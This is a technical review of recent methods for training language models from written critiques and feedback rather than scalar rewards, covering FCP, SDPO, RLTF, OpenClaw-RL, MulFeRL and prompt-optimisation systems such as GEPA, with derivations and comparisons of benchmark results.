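The effect of this training follows from Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives response $o$ to prompt $x$, and $p(c \mid x, o)$ for the probability that the response then receives feedback $c$. The probability of both happening is their product. Dividing by the total probability of that feedback over all possible responses gives the posterior, the probability that a response with feedback $c$ was $o$:

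$$P(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o')}$$

Suppose the reference model can write only two functions for removing duplicates. With probability 0.9 it writes the one that loses the order, and with probability 0.1 it writes the one that keeps it. The reviewer is a little careless and praises the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. The total probability of praise is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The probability of the function that keeps the order, given praise, is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, up from 0.10.

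Nobody has to calculate these probabilities during training. In a typical sample of 100 responses, the counts would be:

| Function | Praised | Criticised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the order | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Keeps the order | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 training examples that begin with praise, 8 contain the function that keeps the order. The model therefore predicts the response after praise best by giving that function a probability of 8/26, which is the posterior. This is why Luo and colleagues train by maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL divergence from the posterior to the policy. Minimising the reverse KL would correspond to maximising a reward, the logarithm of the probability of praise, which nobody can compute for a human reviewer.

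Even after this training, the model in the example would write the wrong function 69% of the time. FCP therefore adds an online stage, in which the policy writes new responses with praise in the prompt, a judge comments on them, and the policy trains on the responses paired with the comments they actually received. If the policy writes a bad response when prompted with praise, that response becomes an example of what to write after criticism. In the example, each ideal round multiplies the odds in favour of the better function by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The probability of the better function after praise would rise from 0.31 to 0.64 after one online round and to 0.88 after two.

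The calculation is simple because the reviewer chooses between only two comments. Real critiques are nearly all different, so the model has to generalise from one wording to another. Luo and colleagues hope it will also combine what it learns from different critiques. They compare FCP with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. Similarly, a model that has seen "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might be able to write a response that is both correct and compact. Their proof covers only feedback that occurs in the training data, and their tests of individual conditions used comments from that data, so neither shows whether the model can follow a new combination.

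FCP also uses a correction differently than a person would. A programmer who read "It doesn't keep the original order" would fix the function. Hübotter and colleagues explain that FCP treats feedback as a goal, so training on that comment makes the model better at writing functions that deserve it. The model learns to write a working function only if it sometimes writes one and a reviewer praises it.

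### Results on mathematics

Luo and colleagues tested FCP on Qwen2.5-7B-base, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 251,000 mathematics problems. For the offline stage, the model attempted each problem eight times. The researchers dropped the problems it got right every time or wrong every time, and kept one correct and one incorrect attempt at each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model given the reference answer in its prompt, commented on each attempt and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the comments, although they used the scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

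They compared FCP with two methods that use numbers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on correct responses, and GRPO trained on GPT-5-nano's scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of general reasoning, for which they trained separately:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
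| FCP, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Offline, FCP did slightly worse than rejection sampling, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise in FCP's unfiltered training data. Nearly all of FCP's improvement on mathematics came from the online stage, which supports their view that interaction matters more than the form of the feedback.

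FCP's final lead over GRPO in mathematics is too small to mean much. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either would change the average by 0.67 points, more than twice the gap. FCP did better on three benchmarks and GRPO on two. The result shows that, with the same judge, comments can train a model about as well as scores. It leaves open whether FCP can match GRPO at its best in mathematics, where a program can check answers exactly and GPT-5-nano's scores aren't needed.

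The comments were also unusually vague. GPT-5-nano was told to use only adjectives and adverbs in its summary of each response, and not to mention where the response went wrong or how to improve it. One example comment in the instructions was "The answer is totally wrong. It lacks soundness and is not complete." Separate marks for correctness, rigour and clarity could convey nearly as much. So the experiment tests whether words can replace a score, but not whether the detail in a good critique improves training.

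Luo and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned what the comments meant. They gave it different comments before the problems in MATH500, one of the five benchmarks:

| Comment before the problem | Accuracy | Responses with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for accuracy, clarity and concision | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
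| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The original model scored 63.8%, so FCP had learned to write much worse responses on request without losing the ability to write good ones. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was better at mathematics, but the comments had little effect on its score, which stayed between 76% and 78% whichever one it was given.

The same figures show how far FCP is from the posterior it is meant to learn. If the judge calls only correct responses correct, the exact posterior after that comment contains no wrong answers, and accuracy would be 100%. But the model has to start writing before anyone knows whether its answer will be right. Features it can control from the first line, such as length or the use of code, are easier to produce than correctness. When the comment described the response as correct but with superfluous code,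 code became much more common and accuracy fell by 15 points.

### Learning to write the critique

Critique fine-tuning reverses the task. The model reads a problem and an attempted solution, and learns to write the critique. Luo and colleagues set out the difference between the methods in terms of what the model reads and what it learns to write:

| Method | Reads | Learns to write |
|---|---|---|
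| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompt | Response |
| Critique fine-tuning | Prompt and response | Critique |
| FCP | Prompt and critique | Response |

When Luo and colleagues applied critique fine-tuning to the comments from their experiment, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They see this as showing an advantage of FCP, which can use coarse feedback that critique fine-tuning cannot. They acknowledge that critique fine-tuning can work well with detailed critiques. A model has to work through some algebra to learn to explain an algebra mistake, but learning to write "lacks soundness" only gives it practice in writing vague remarks.

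Song and colleagues' results suggest that the type of critique and what else the model is learning both matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards while also teaching it to predict critiques by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, accuracy reached 88.0%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO alone. Predicting critiques can therefore help a model solve problems, at least when combined with a reward.

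### Sensitivity to settings and to the wording of praise

FCP's 38.7% in mathematics depends on how the online training is set up. In the default setting for their further experiments, Luo and colleagues collected responses to 512 prompts and made one update before collecting more. This gave 35.3%, about 3 points below GRPO's main result. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Average accuracy |
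|---|---|
| None | 35.3% |
| 2,048 prompts and four updates per round | 38.7% |
| Smaller training batches | 37.7% |
| A loss that corrects for response length | 36.0% |
| Different problems in the online stage | 34.3% |
| Different praise for each attempt at a problem | 34.1% |
| Comments in the style of an ordinary user | 32.8% |

The choice of batch size alone made a difference of 3.4 points, over ten times FCP's lead over GRPO.

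The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to train on what users write. Here GPT-5-nano imitated a user, writing remarks such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." The model trained on these remarks finished 5.8 points above where it started, though 2.5 points below where it finished with the reviewer's comments. That is encouraging, since ordinary users write many such remarks. But GPT-5-nano could see the reference answer, while real users often ask for help because they don't know the answer, and they may praise a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

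A more serious problem appeared when the praise mentioned length. If the prompt asked for a response that deserved to be called concise, the model wrote a short one and the judge called it concise. Training then made short responses more likely after that comment, so responses in the next round were even shorter. Average length kept falling and the training loss became unstable. When Luo and colleagues removed every comment about length from the praise used in the online stage, responses grew steadily longer instead, as they typically do in GRPO training on mathematics.

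The compounding that makes the online stage work also causes this failure. In the two-function example, repeated rounds multiply the odds of whatever earns the praise. This is harmless when the praise is for keeping the order, but a response can nearly always be more concise, and the method has no rule for when to stop. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of praise are safe to ask for repeatedly, much as the designer of a reward has to decide what to leave out of it.

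### Successors in 2026

Luo and colleagues describe their experiments as a pilot on one base model. The paper's code repository, sail-sg's *FCP (Feedback Conditional Policy)* (2025), has included trained models since January 2026, which makes the results easier to check. Several later methods train on critiques too, but most also use a reward.

Song and colleagues also use corrected responses. Their model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again, then learns to give the second answer without the critique. Unlike the earlier imitation methods, theirs also learns from second attempts that fail. Each second attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one first attempt in four succeeds, and after the critiques all four second attempts succeed. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 0.75, whereas GRPO would compare the second attempts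 with each other and give them all 0.

This method and the one that predicts critiques both did better than GRPO when the trained model had only one attempt and no feedback:

| Task | GRPO | Imitating second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (score out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are large on puzzles and stories and small on MATH500. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, imitating second attempts worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of the benefit may come from the critic's greater knowledge, since Qwen3-235B is far stronger than the model it corrected. They also tried the older method of imitating only successful corrections, which did worse than their own method because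 the model learned nothing from failed corrections. Their main comparison does not include FCP.

Other researchers have combined verbal feedback with scalar rewards in similar ways. *MulFeRL* (2026) keeps a verifier that marks answers right or wrong, and adds verbal feedback for failed attempts, where the marks give GRPO little or nothing to compare. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge supplies both a reward and a comment, and the model learns from its first draft and from the revision it writes after reading the comment. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest combining FCP with verifiable rewards. This work suggests that researchers who have a reliable reward see little reason to give it up, though it doesn't prove that a reward is necessary.

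The case for training without a reward is stronger when no reward is available. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 logged conversations in which real users had replied to a model's answers, with no scores, preference labels or reward model. Their method measures how the user's reply changes the probability of each token in the answer the user received. It doesn't require praise or generate a corrected answer. The model improved slightly on tests of instruction-following and general helpfulness and did not get worse at mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

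## Using feedback to correct individual tokens

Other researchers add Kleine Buening and colleagues' token-by-token measure of feedback to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model still trains on its own rollouts, but the feedback helps determine which tokens become more or less likely. GRPO needs many rollouts to trace a program's failure to its one faulty line, whereas an error message that identifies the line might do so immediately.

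### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). One model plays two roles. The student is the model when its prompt contains only the question, and the self-teacher is the same model when its prompt also contains the feedback. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a question, usually several times.
2. The environment returns feedback on each answer, such as an error message.
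3. The software adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the model over the answer it has already written. At each position, it records the probability that the model now gives to each possible next token.
4. The software updates the student so that its probabilities, without the feedback, move towards the recorded ones.

The third step is cheap because the model writes nothing new, and it can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel. The loss in the fourth step is

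$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{stopgrad}\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The student comes first, so this is the reverse KL divergence. "Stopgrad" means that the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

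Hübotter and colleagues prove that following this loss amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each possible token ŷ at each position:

$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \log \frac{\pi(\hat{y} \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Developers can therefore keep most of their GRPO code and replace only the advantages.

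In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes one that returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so removing the "+ 1" is enough to correct the function. When the prompt included this feedback but no corrected function, most of the answer's tokens kept roughly the same probability, and the drop was mainly in the part of the range that needed changing.

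These invented probabilities show the arithmetic:

| Possible token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, which the model wrote | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| `+` after `n`, which the model wrote | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| `)` after `n`, which the model did not write | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 |

The loss covers the alternatives at each position, so training makes the closing bracket more likely even though the model did not write it there. To save memory, the software compares only the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens and treats the rest as one group. GRPO can directly reinforce the bracket only if another rollout contains it.

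The example also shows a risk. "From 1 to n" normally includes n, so the comment expresses one person's preference more than it corrects a mistake. The student trains without the comment in its prompt, so it learns to leave out n for anyone who makes the same request.

Using the model as its own teacher can also make training unstable, since every update to the student changes the teacher. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting weights, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two methods that let the teacher change slowly. Most of the benefit therefore came from feedback that the original model could already use.

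### Results on programming and science

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems released between February and May 2025. The feedback gave details such as the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. Hübotter and colleagues also measured how much each method damaged the model's other abilities, using four scores for instruction-following, writing and general knowledge:

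| Training of Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v6 | Average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| Imitating the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. The second row shows a version of imitating corrected responses that keeps only those that pass the tests. It generated twice as many answers per step as SDPO but did only slightly better than GRPO. Correcting the student's own attempts worked better than giving it good answers to copy.

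The 48.8% needs careful interpretation, because training and validation appear to use the same 131 problems. The validation tests include all the tests used in training and about as many new ones. This overlap doesn't favour SDPO over GRPO, since both were trained on the same problems. But it weakens the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scores 40.5% on the public leaderboard without that training.

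SDPO can also work where the environment returns only right or wrong. If one attempt in a group succeeds, SDPO puts it in the teacher's prompt as an example solution for the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on four sciences and on choosing the right software tool, using Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct. They report an average score of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO after five hours of training. Nearly all of that lead comes from chemistry, where Olmo3 reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. On the other four tasks, SDPO's listed scores are only 0.4 points higher on average, and GRPO did better on biology with both models.

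SDPO's answers in these tests were about a third as long as GRPO's. One GRPO answer to a chemistry question contained the word "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation four times. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, but *MulFeRL* warns that training a model to match a teacher that has extra information may also remove useful self-correction.

In an independent comparison, *MulFeRL* found almost no advantage for SDPO over GRPO. It trained two models on mathematics problems, using feedback from GPT-4o, and tested them on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, SDPO averaged 38.8% and GRPO 39.6%. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SDPO averaged 61.5% and GRPO 61.2%. Part of the reason may again be that SDPO, as a rival's method, was tuned less carefully, but the subject could matter too. A compiler can report the line where a program failed, whereas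 a mistake in a proof may affect every later step.

### Where the improvement comes from

SDPO differs from GRPO in that it uses more informative feedback and gives each token its own advantage. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, giving every token in it the same value, as GRPO does. This version still beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench. Giving each token a separate advantage improved the results further, and the full method, which also assigns advantages to alternative tokens at each position, did best. Feedback can therefore improve training even when it is reduced to one number per answer, though some of the benefit is lost.

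They also varied what the teacher's prompt contained, with these results after 60 training steps:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct answer from the same group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. SDPO's large lead depended on combining error messages with the model's own correct answers, which can be identified only because a program has tested them. Error messages help most when the model has not yet produced a correct answer. Including the failed attempt in the prompt made results worse because the teacher tended to repeat it. The teacher's new answers got the same output from the environment 30% of the time,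 up from 10%. The student's answers also became less varied.

The role of the error messages was clearer when Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time until it found a solution. In this setting, GRPO learns nothing before the first success. They chose 19 LiveCodeBench problems that the model rarely solved, including nine that it solved in fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts. On those nine, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt.

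On 15 of the 19 problems, the teacher never succeeded in writing its own answer after one round of feedback. It could still improve the student, because lowering the probability of a faulty token doesn't require a complete solution. Methods that imitate corrected answers have no examples to train on until a correction succeeds.

Hübotter and colleagues' claim that SDPO finds solutions with three times fewer attempts applies to the point where each method has solved 22% of the very hard problems. Averaged over all 19 problems, SDPO took 894 attempts and repeated sampling took 1,145, a ratio of 1.3. The true ratio may be larger, because the average counts every failed search as 2,750 attempts. Repeated sampling was faster on eight of the problems.

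### Larger models teach themselves better

A self-teacher is useful only if the model can work out from the feedback what went wrong. Larger models are generally better at using information in their prompts, so SDPO should help them more. Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on LiveCodeBench using Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. SDPO was slightly better on the smaller models but much better on the larger ones. With the older Qwen2.5 models, it did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters but better at 7 billion.

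One remedy for weak models is to mix the two advantages:

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{SDPO}}$$

The argument for mixing GRPO's and SDPO's advantages is that they have different flaws. GRPO's are noisy but correct on average, since they come from the rewards the model received. SDPO's come from the model's interpretation of the feedback, which may be wrong in the same way every time, so following them isn't guaranteed to raise the reward. With λ = 0.9, the mixture did much better than SDPO alone on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and slightly worse on the larger ones.

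Hübotter and colleagues suggest that a scalar reward can harm a strong model, but a small difference at one setting of λ, where GRPO had nine times the weight, is weak evidence for this. The evidence on model size also stops at 8 billion parameters, so it shows that very small models are poor self-teachers but not that the advantage keeps growing above that size.

### Learning from a second attempt or from the critique

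SDPO uses the feedback to re-score the first answer, whereas Song and colleagues have the model write a second answer after reading a critique. Simply rewarding good second answers can teach the model to respond well to critiques without making it better at answering alone. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way with GRPO, its first answers to the Knights and Knaves puzzles were correct 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO.

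Their first method, RLTF-SD, is the one described earlier that imitates second attempts. If y₁ is the second answer, x₀ is the prompt without the critique and A is the second answer's advantage over the first attempts, the update follows

$$A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

This pushes every token of the second answer in the same direction, so the critique affects individual tokens only through the rewrite. If the model changes one line in response to the critique, the unchanged lines get the same push as the corrected line.

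The formula also deliberately leaves out a correction. The model wrote the second answer with the critique in its prompt, and some of those answers would be very unlikely without it. An exact method would multiply each update by π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁), where x₁ is the prompt with the critique. This ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If each is 1% more likely, the ratio is about 7. A few answers would then dominate the training. Song and colleagues found that training was unstable even when they capped the ratio, and that leaving it out gave the best results.

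Their second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict critiques by adding the loss −log π(c | x, y), where x is the question, y is the answer and c is the critique. This loss provides a signal for every token of the critique, but it does not directly identify which tokens of the answer to change.

Song and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model using the same internal representations to answer questions and to predict critiques. With rewards alone, a model that succeeds with probability ε needs roughly 1/ε attempts to get a useful estimate of even one part of the update. Before training, Llama solved about one Binary Matrix puzzle in a thousand, so it would need about 1,000 attempts. With critiques, the model can learn from every failure, and learning to predict the critiques may also improve its answers. Their proof assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of rollouts, so it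 supports this explanation only for the early stages of training.

Both methods improved on ordinary GRPO on all the benchmarks, including several beyond the puzzles, mathematics and stories described earlier. The scores are for first answers, with no feedback available:

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
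| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Rewarding second answers generally does little for first ones, but Binary Matrix is an exception. The gain on AIME 2024 is small in absolute terms, since the best score amounts to fewer than three correct answers out of 30. The gains are largest on puzzles where the training and test problems are most alike.

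When no outside feedback is available, a model trained with RLTF-FM can also critique its own answer and then revise it. Song and colleagues tried up to five rounds of this on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Models that had learned to predict critiques revised their answers more successfully than models trained with rewards alone, though the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

### Separating a verdict from a correction

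Ordinary users give less systematic feedback than the test programs and critique-writing models discussed so far. A user who writes "Thanks, looks good" approves of an answer without explaining how to change it, while one who writes "you should have checked the file first" both criticises the answer and gives an instruction. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the judgement evaluative information and the instruction directive information, and extract them separately. Their system trains OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works on a user's computer, while people are using it.

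After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. If it finds a useful correction there, it also rewrites the correction as a short hint. A repeated question may lead to a −1 with no hint, while an error message that points to a line can lead to both a −1 and a hint.

The vote and the hint enter training as two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + w_{\text{OPD}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}$$

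Both weights are 1 by default. The first loss uses the vote as the advantage of every token, because a live conversation has only one answer to each request and so no group to compare it with. The second loss uses the hint as SDPO uses feedback, by comparing the model's token probabilities with and without the hint in its prompt. When a reply contains no correction, only the vote affects training.

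A vague or mistaken hint can change the model's probabilities drastically, so Wang and colleagues add two safeguards. First, the judge writes three hints, and the system picks the one that gives the greatest overlap between the student's four most likely tokens at each position and the teacher's. Second, in the experiments with users, the system limits the log ratio for each token to between −1 and 1, so the −2.25 in the table above would become −1. These safeguards make training steadier, but they favour hints close to what the model might have done anyway. The system may therefore choose a less useful hint over a correct one that requires something unfamiliar.

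To test the system, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play three users who gave OpenClaw work based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in their first message. Training succeeded when the assistant's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table shows how many sessions this took on average, including for two systems that store what they learn outside the model:

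| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints was the fastest way to change the weights. Votes alone were about twice as fast as hints alone with a shared model and about 1.4 times as fast with separate models. Part of the reason is that the experiment recognised the simulated preferences by simple features, such as bold text, a length of at least 100 tokens or a phrase like "well done!", which a model can learn from approval and disapproval. Hints are also available less often than votes. For a user with a separate model, the combination was no faster than storing the preferences in memory.

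The hints also had to be well chosen. A 32-billion-parameter assistant took 15.8 sessions to adapt with votes alone, 16.1 with votes and randomly chosen hints, and about 12.5 with votes and the best-overlapping hints. It adapted no faster than the 4-billion-parameter assistant in the table, so the effect of model size in SDPO doesn't carry over to this test.

Earlier results were more favourable to hints. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reported that votes and hints together raised the student's satisfaction score from 0.17 to 0.76 in eight training steps. Votes alone and hints alone had each reached 0.25 by then, but hints alone reached 0.72 after 16 steps. These scores measure satisfaction after a fixed amount of training, so they aren't directly comparable with the session counts in the table.

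### Using feedback only when every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* uses language feedback only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. If some succeed and others fail, it trains with ordinary GRPO, since the rewards already show which attempts were better. If all eight succeed, it moves on to the next problem.

GPT-4o then writes one comment for the whole group, naming the main problem and the steps needed to fix it. The software inserts the comment into a fixed place at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model tries eight more times. There are three possible outcomes:

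- If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the failed ones in the same group.
- If all of them succeed, GRPO has nothing to compare, so the system pairs each new success with a failure from the previous group.
- If all of them fail, the model gets another comment. After two unsuccessful rounds of feedback, the system abandons the problem without an update.

For the pairs in the second case, the loss is

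$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+) - s(y^-) - \gamma\,]\big)$$

where y⁺ is the success, y⁻ is the failure, and s measures how much more likely the model has become to write an answer since training began, averaged over the answer's length. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, τ controls how sharply the loss reacts, and γ is an optional margin. The loss falls as the successful answer becomes more likely relative to the failed one.

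The verifier alone determines which attempts are good, so a misleading comment wastes computation but cannot by itself turn a wrong answer into a good example. But the comment doesn't identify particular tokens to correct, and its effect depends on whether it helps the model find a successful answer. Unlike RLTF-SD, the update also keeps the comment in the prompt when training the model on new attempts, so the model has to apply what it learns to problems that come without a comment.

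On the eight benchmarks, with no feedback available, MulFeRL averaged 46.3% with Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 68.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both about 7 points above GRPO. On a smaller set of tests, removing the new attempts lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.0% to 16.0%, and removing the loss for pairs lowered it to 19.7%. Part of the gain may come from extra practice, since MulFeRL generates more answers than GRPO in the same number of training steps and uses more compute.

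*MulFeRL* also varied the model that wrote the feedback. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 61.2% with GRPO and no written feedback:

| Source of feedback | SDPO | RLTF-FM | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| A copy of the original model | 60.1% | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 68.4% |

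When the weakest model gave the feedback, SDPO and RLTF-FM did worse than GRPO, and MulFeRL did about as well as GRPO. MulFeRL still scored more than 4 points higher than GRPO when the model's only critic was a copy of itself. The critic's knowledge therefore cannot explain all of MulFeRL's improvement, although better feedback helped every method.

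## Learning stored as instructions and memory

MulFeRL's comments help a model before any weights change, because the model reads them at the start of its next attempts. A developer could skip the training step and instead add the comments to the prompt for later tasks. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues for this approach, called text optimisation, in which critique and revision improve a piece of text while the weights stay fixed. Because a model stores everything it knows in the same weights, an update that teaches one lesson can damage others. Adding a line to a text file leaves the older lines unchanged, and the model can use the new line immediately.

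*DeepEdu-F* (2026) expresses the idea in two equations:

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{edit}(M_t,\, e_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

Here M is a playbook, or list of written lessons, e is the set of edits that follow from task t, and θ stands for the model's weights. Only the playbook changes, so the agent, meaning the model together with its playbook, can get better at its job while the weights stay the same. This isn't training in the sense of updating weights, but developers can also use a playbook to produce training data, and training on that data builds the lessons into the weights.

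### Revising text by trial and critique

An early example is Reflexion (2023), an agent that, after a failed attempt, writes down what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. Tayal and colleagues report that it solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises.

TextGrad (2024) applies critiques to systems made of several model calls. Suppose one call writes a search query and another writes an answer from the results. If the answer lacks a date, TextGrad turns the criticism of the answer into a criticism of the query, which should have asked for the date, and revises the prompt used to write the query. TextGrad calls these criticisms textual gradients because they are passed back through the system much as training passes an error back through a network, although the method doesn't calculate derivatives.

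Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, add a selection step. GEPA starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats the following steps until it runs out of rollouts:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training examples.
2. An evaluator returns a score for each attempt, along with any text it produced on the way, such as compiler errors or a list of failed criteria.
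3. A model reads the prompt, the attempts and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revised prompt scores better on the same examples, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

One prompt in the paper is for the second search in a system that answers questions from several documents. It began as a single line asking for a search query. The revised prompt instructs the model not to rephrase the question but to look for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

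GEPA uses textual feedback to revise prompts and scores to decide which prompts to keep. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three examples and prompt B solves only the third. A has the better average, but B contains a lesson that A lacks, so GEPA revises A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. In an experiment on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, so good critiques without this rule would have produced about half the improvement.

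Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, which changed the weights of the same model using 24,000 rollouts per task:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
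| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average is 6 points higher, and its rollout budgets are between 3 and 13 times smaller. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but continued searching until it had used 3,593. GEPA spent most of its rollouts on validation, which is used only to choose between prompts, but the count excludes the model calls that write the revisions.

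GRPO looks weak in this comparison, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench. However, Agrawal and colleagues note that recent studies have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The results are good evidence that revising a prompt works better than GRPO when rollouts are scarce, but they don't show how well GRPO would do with more rollouts.

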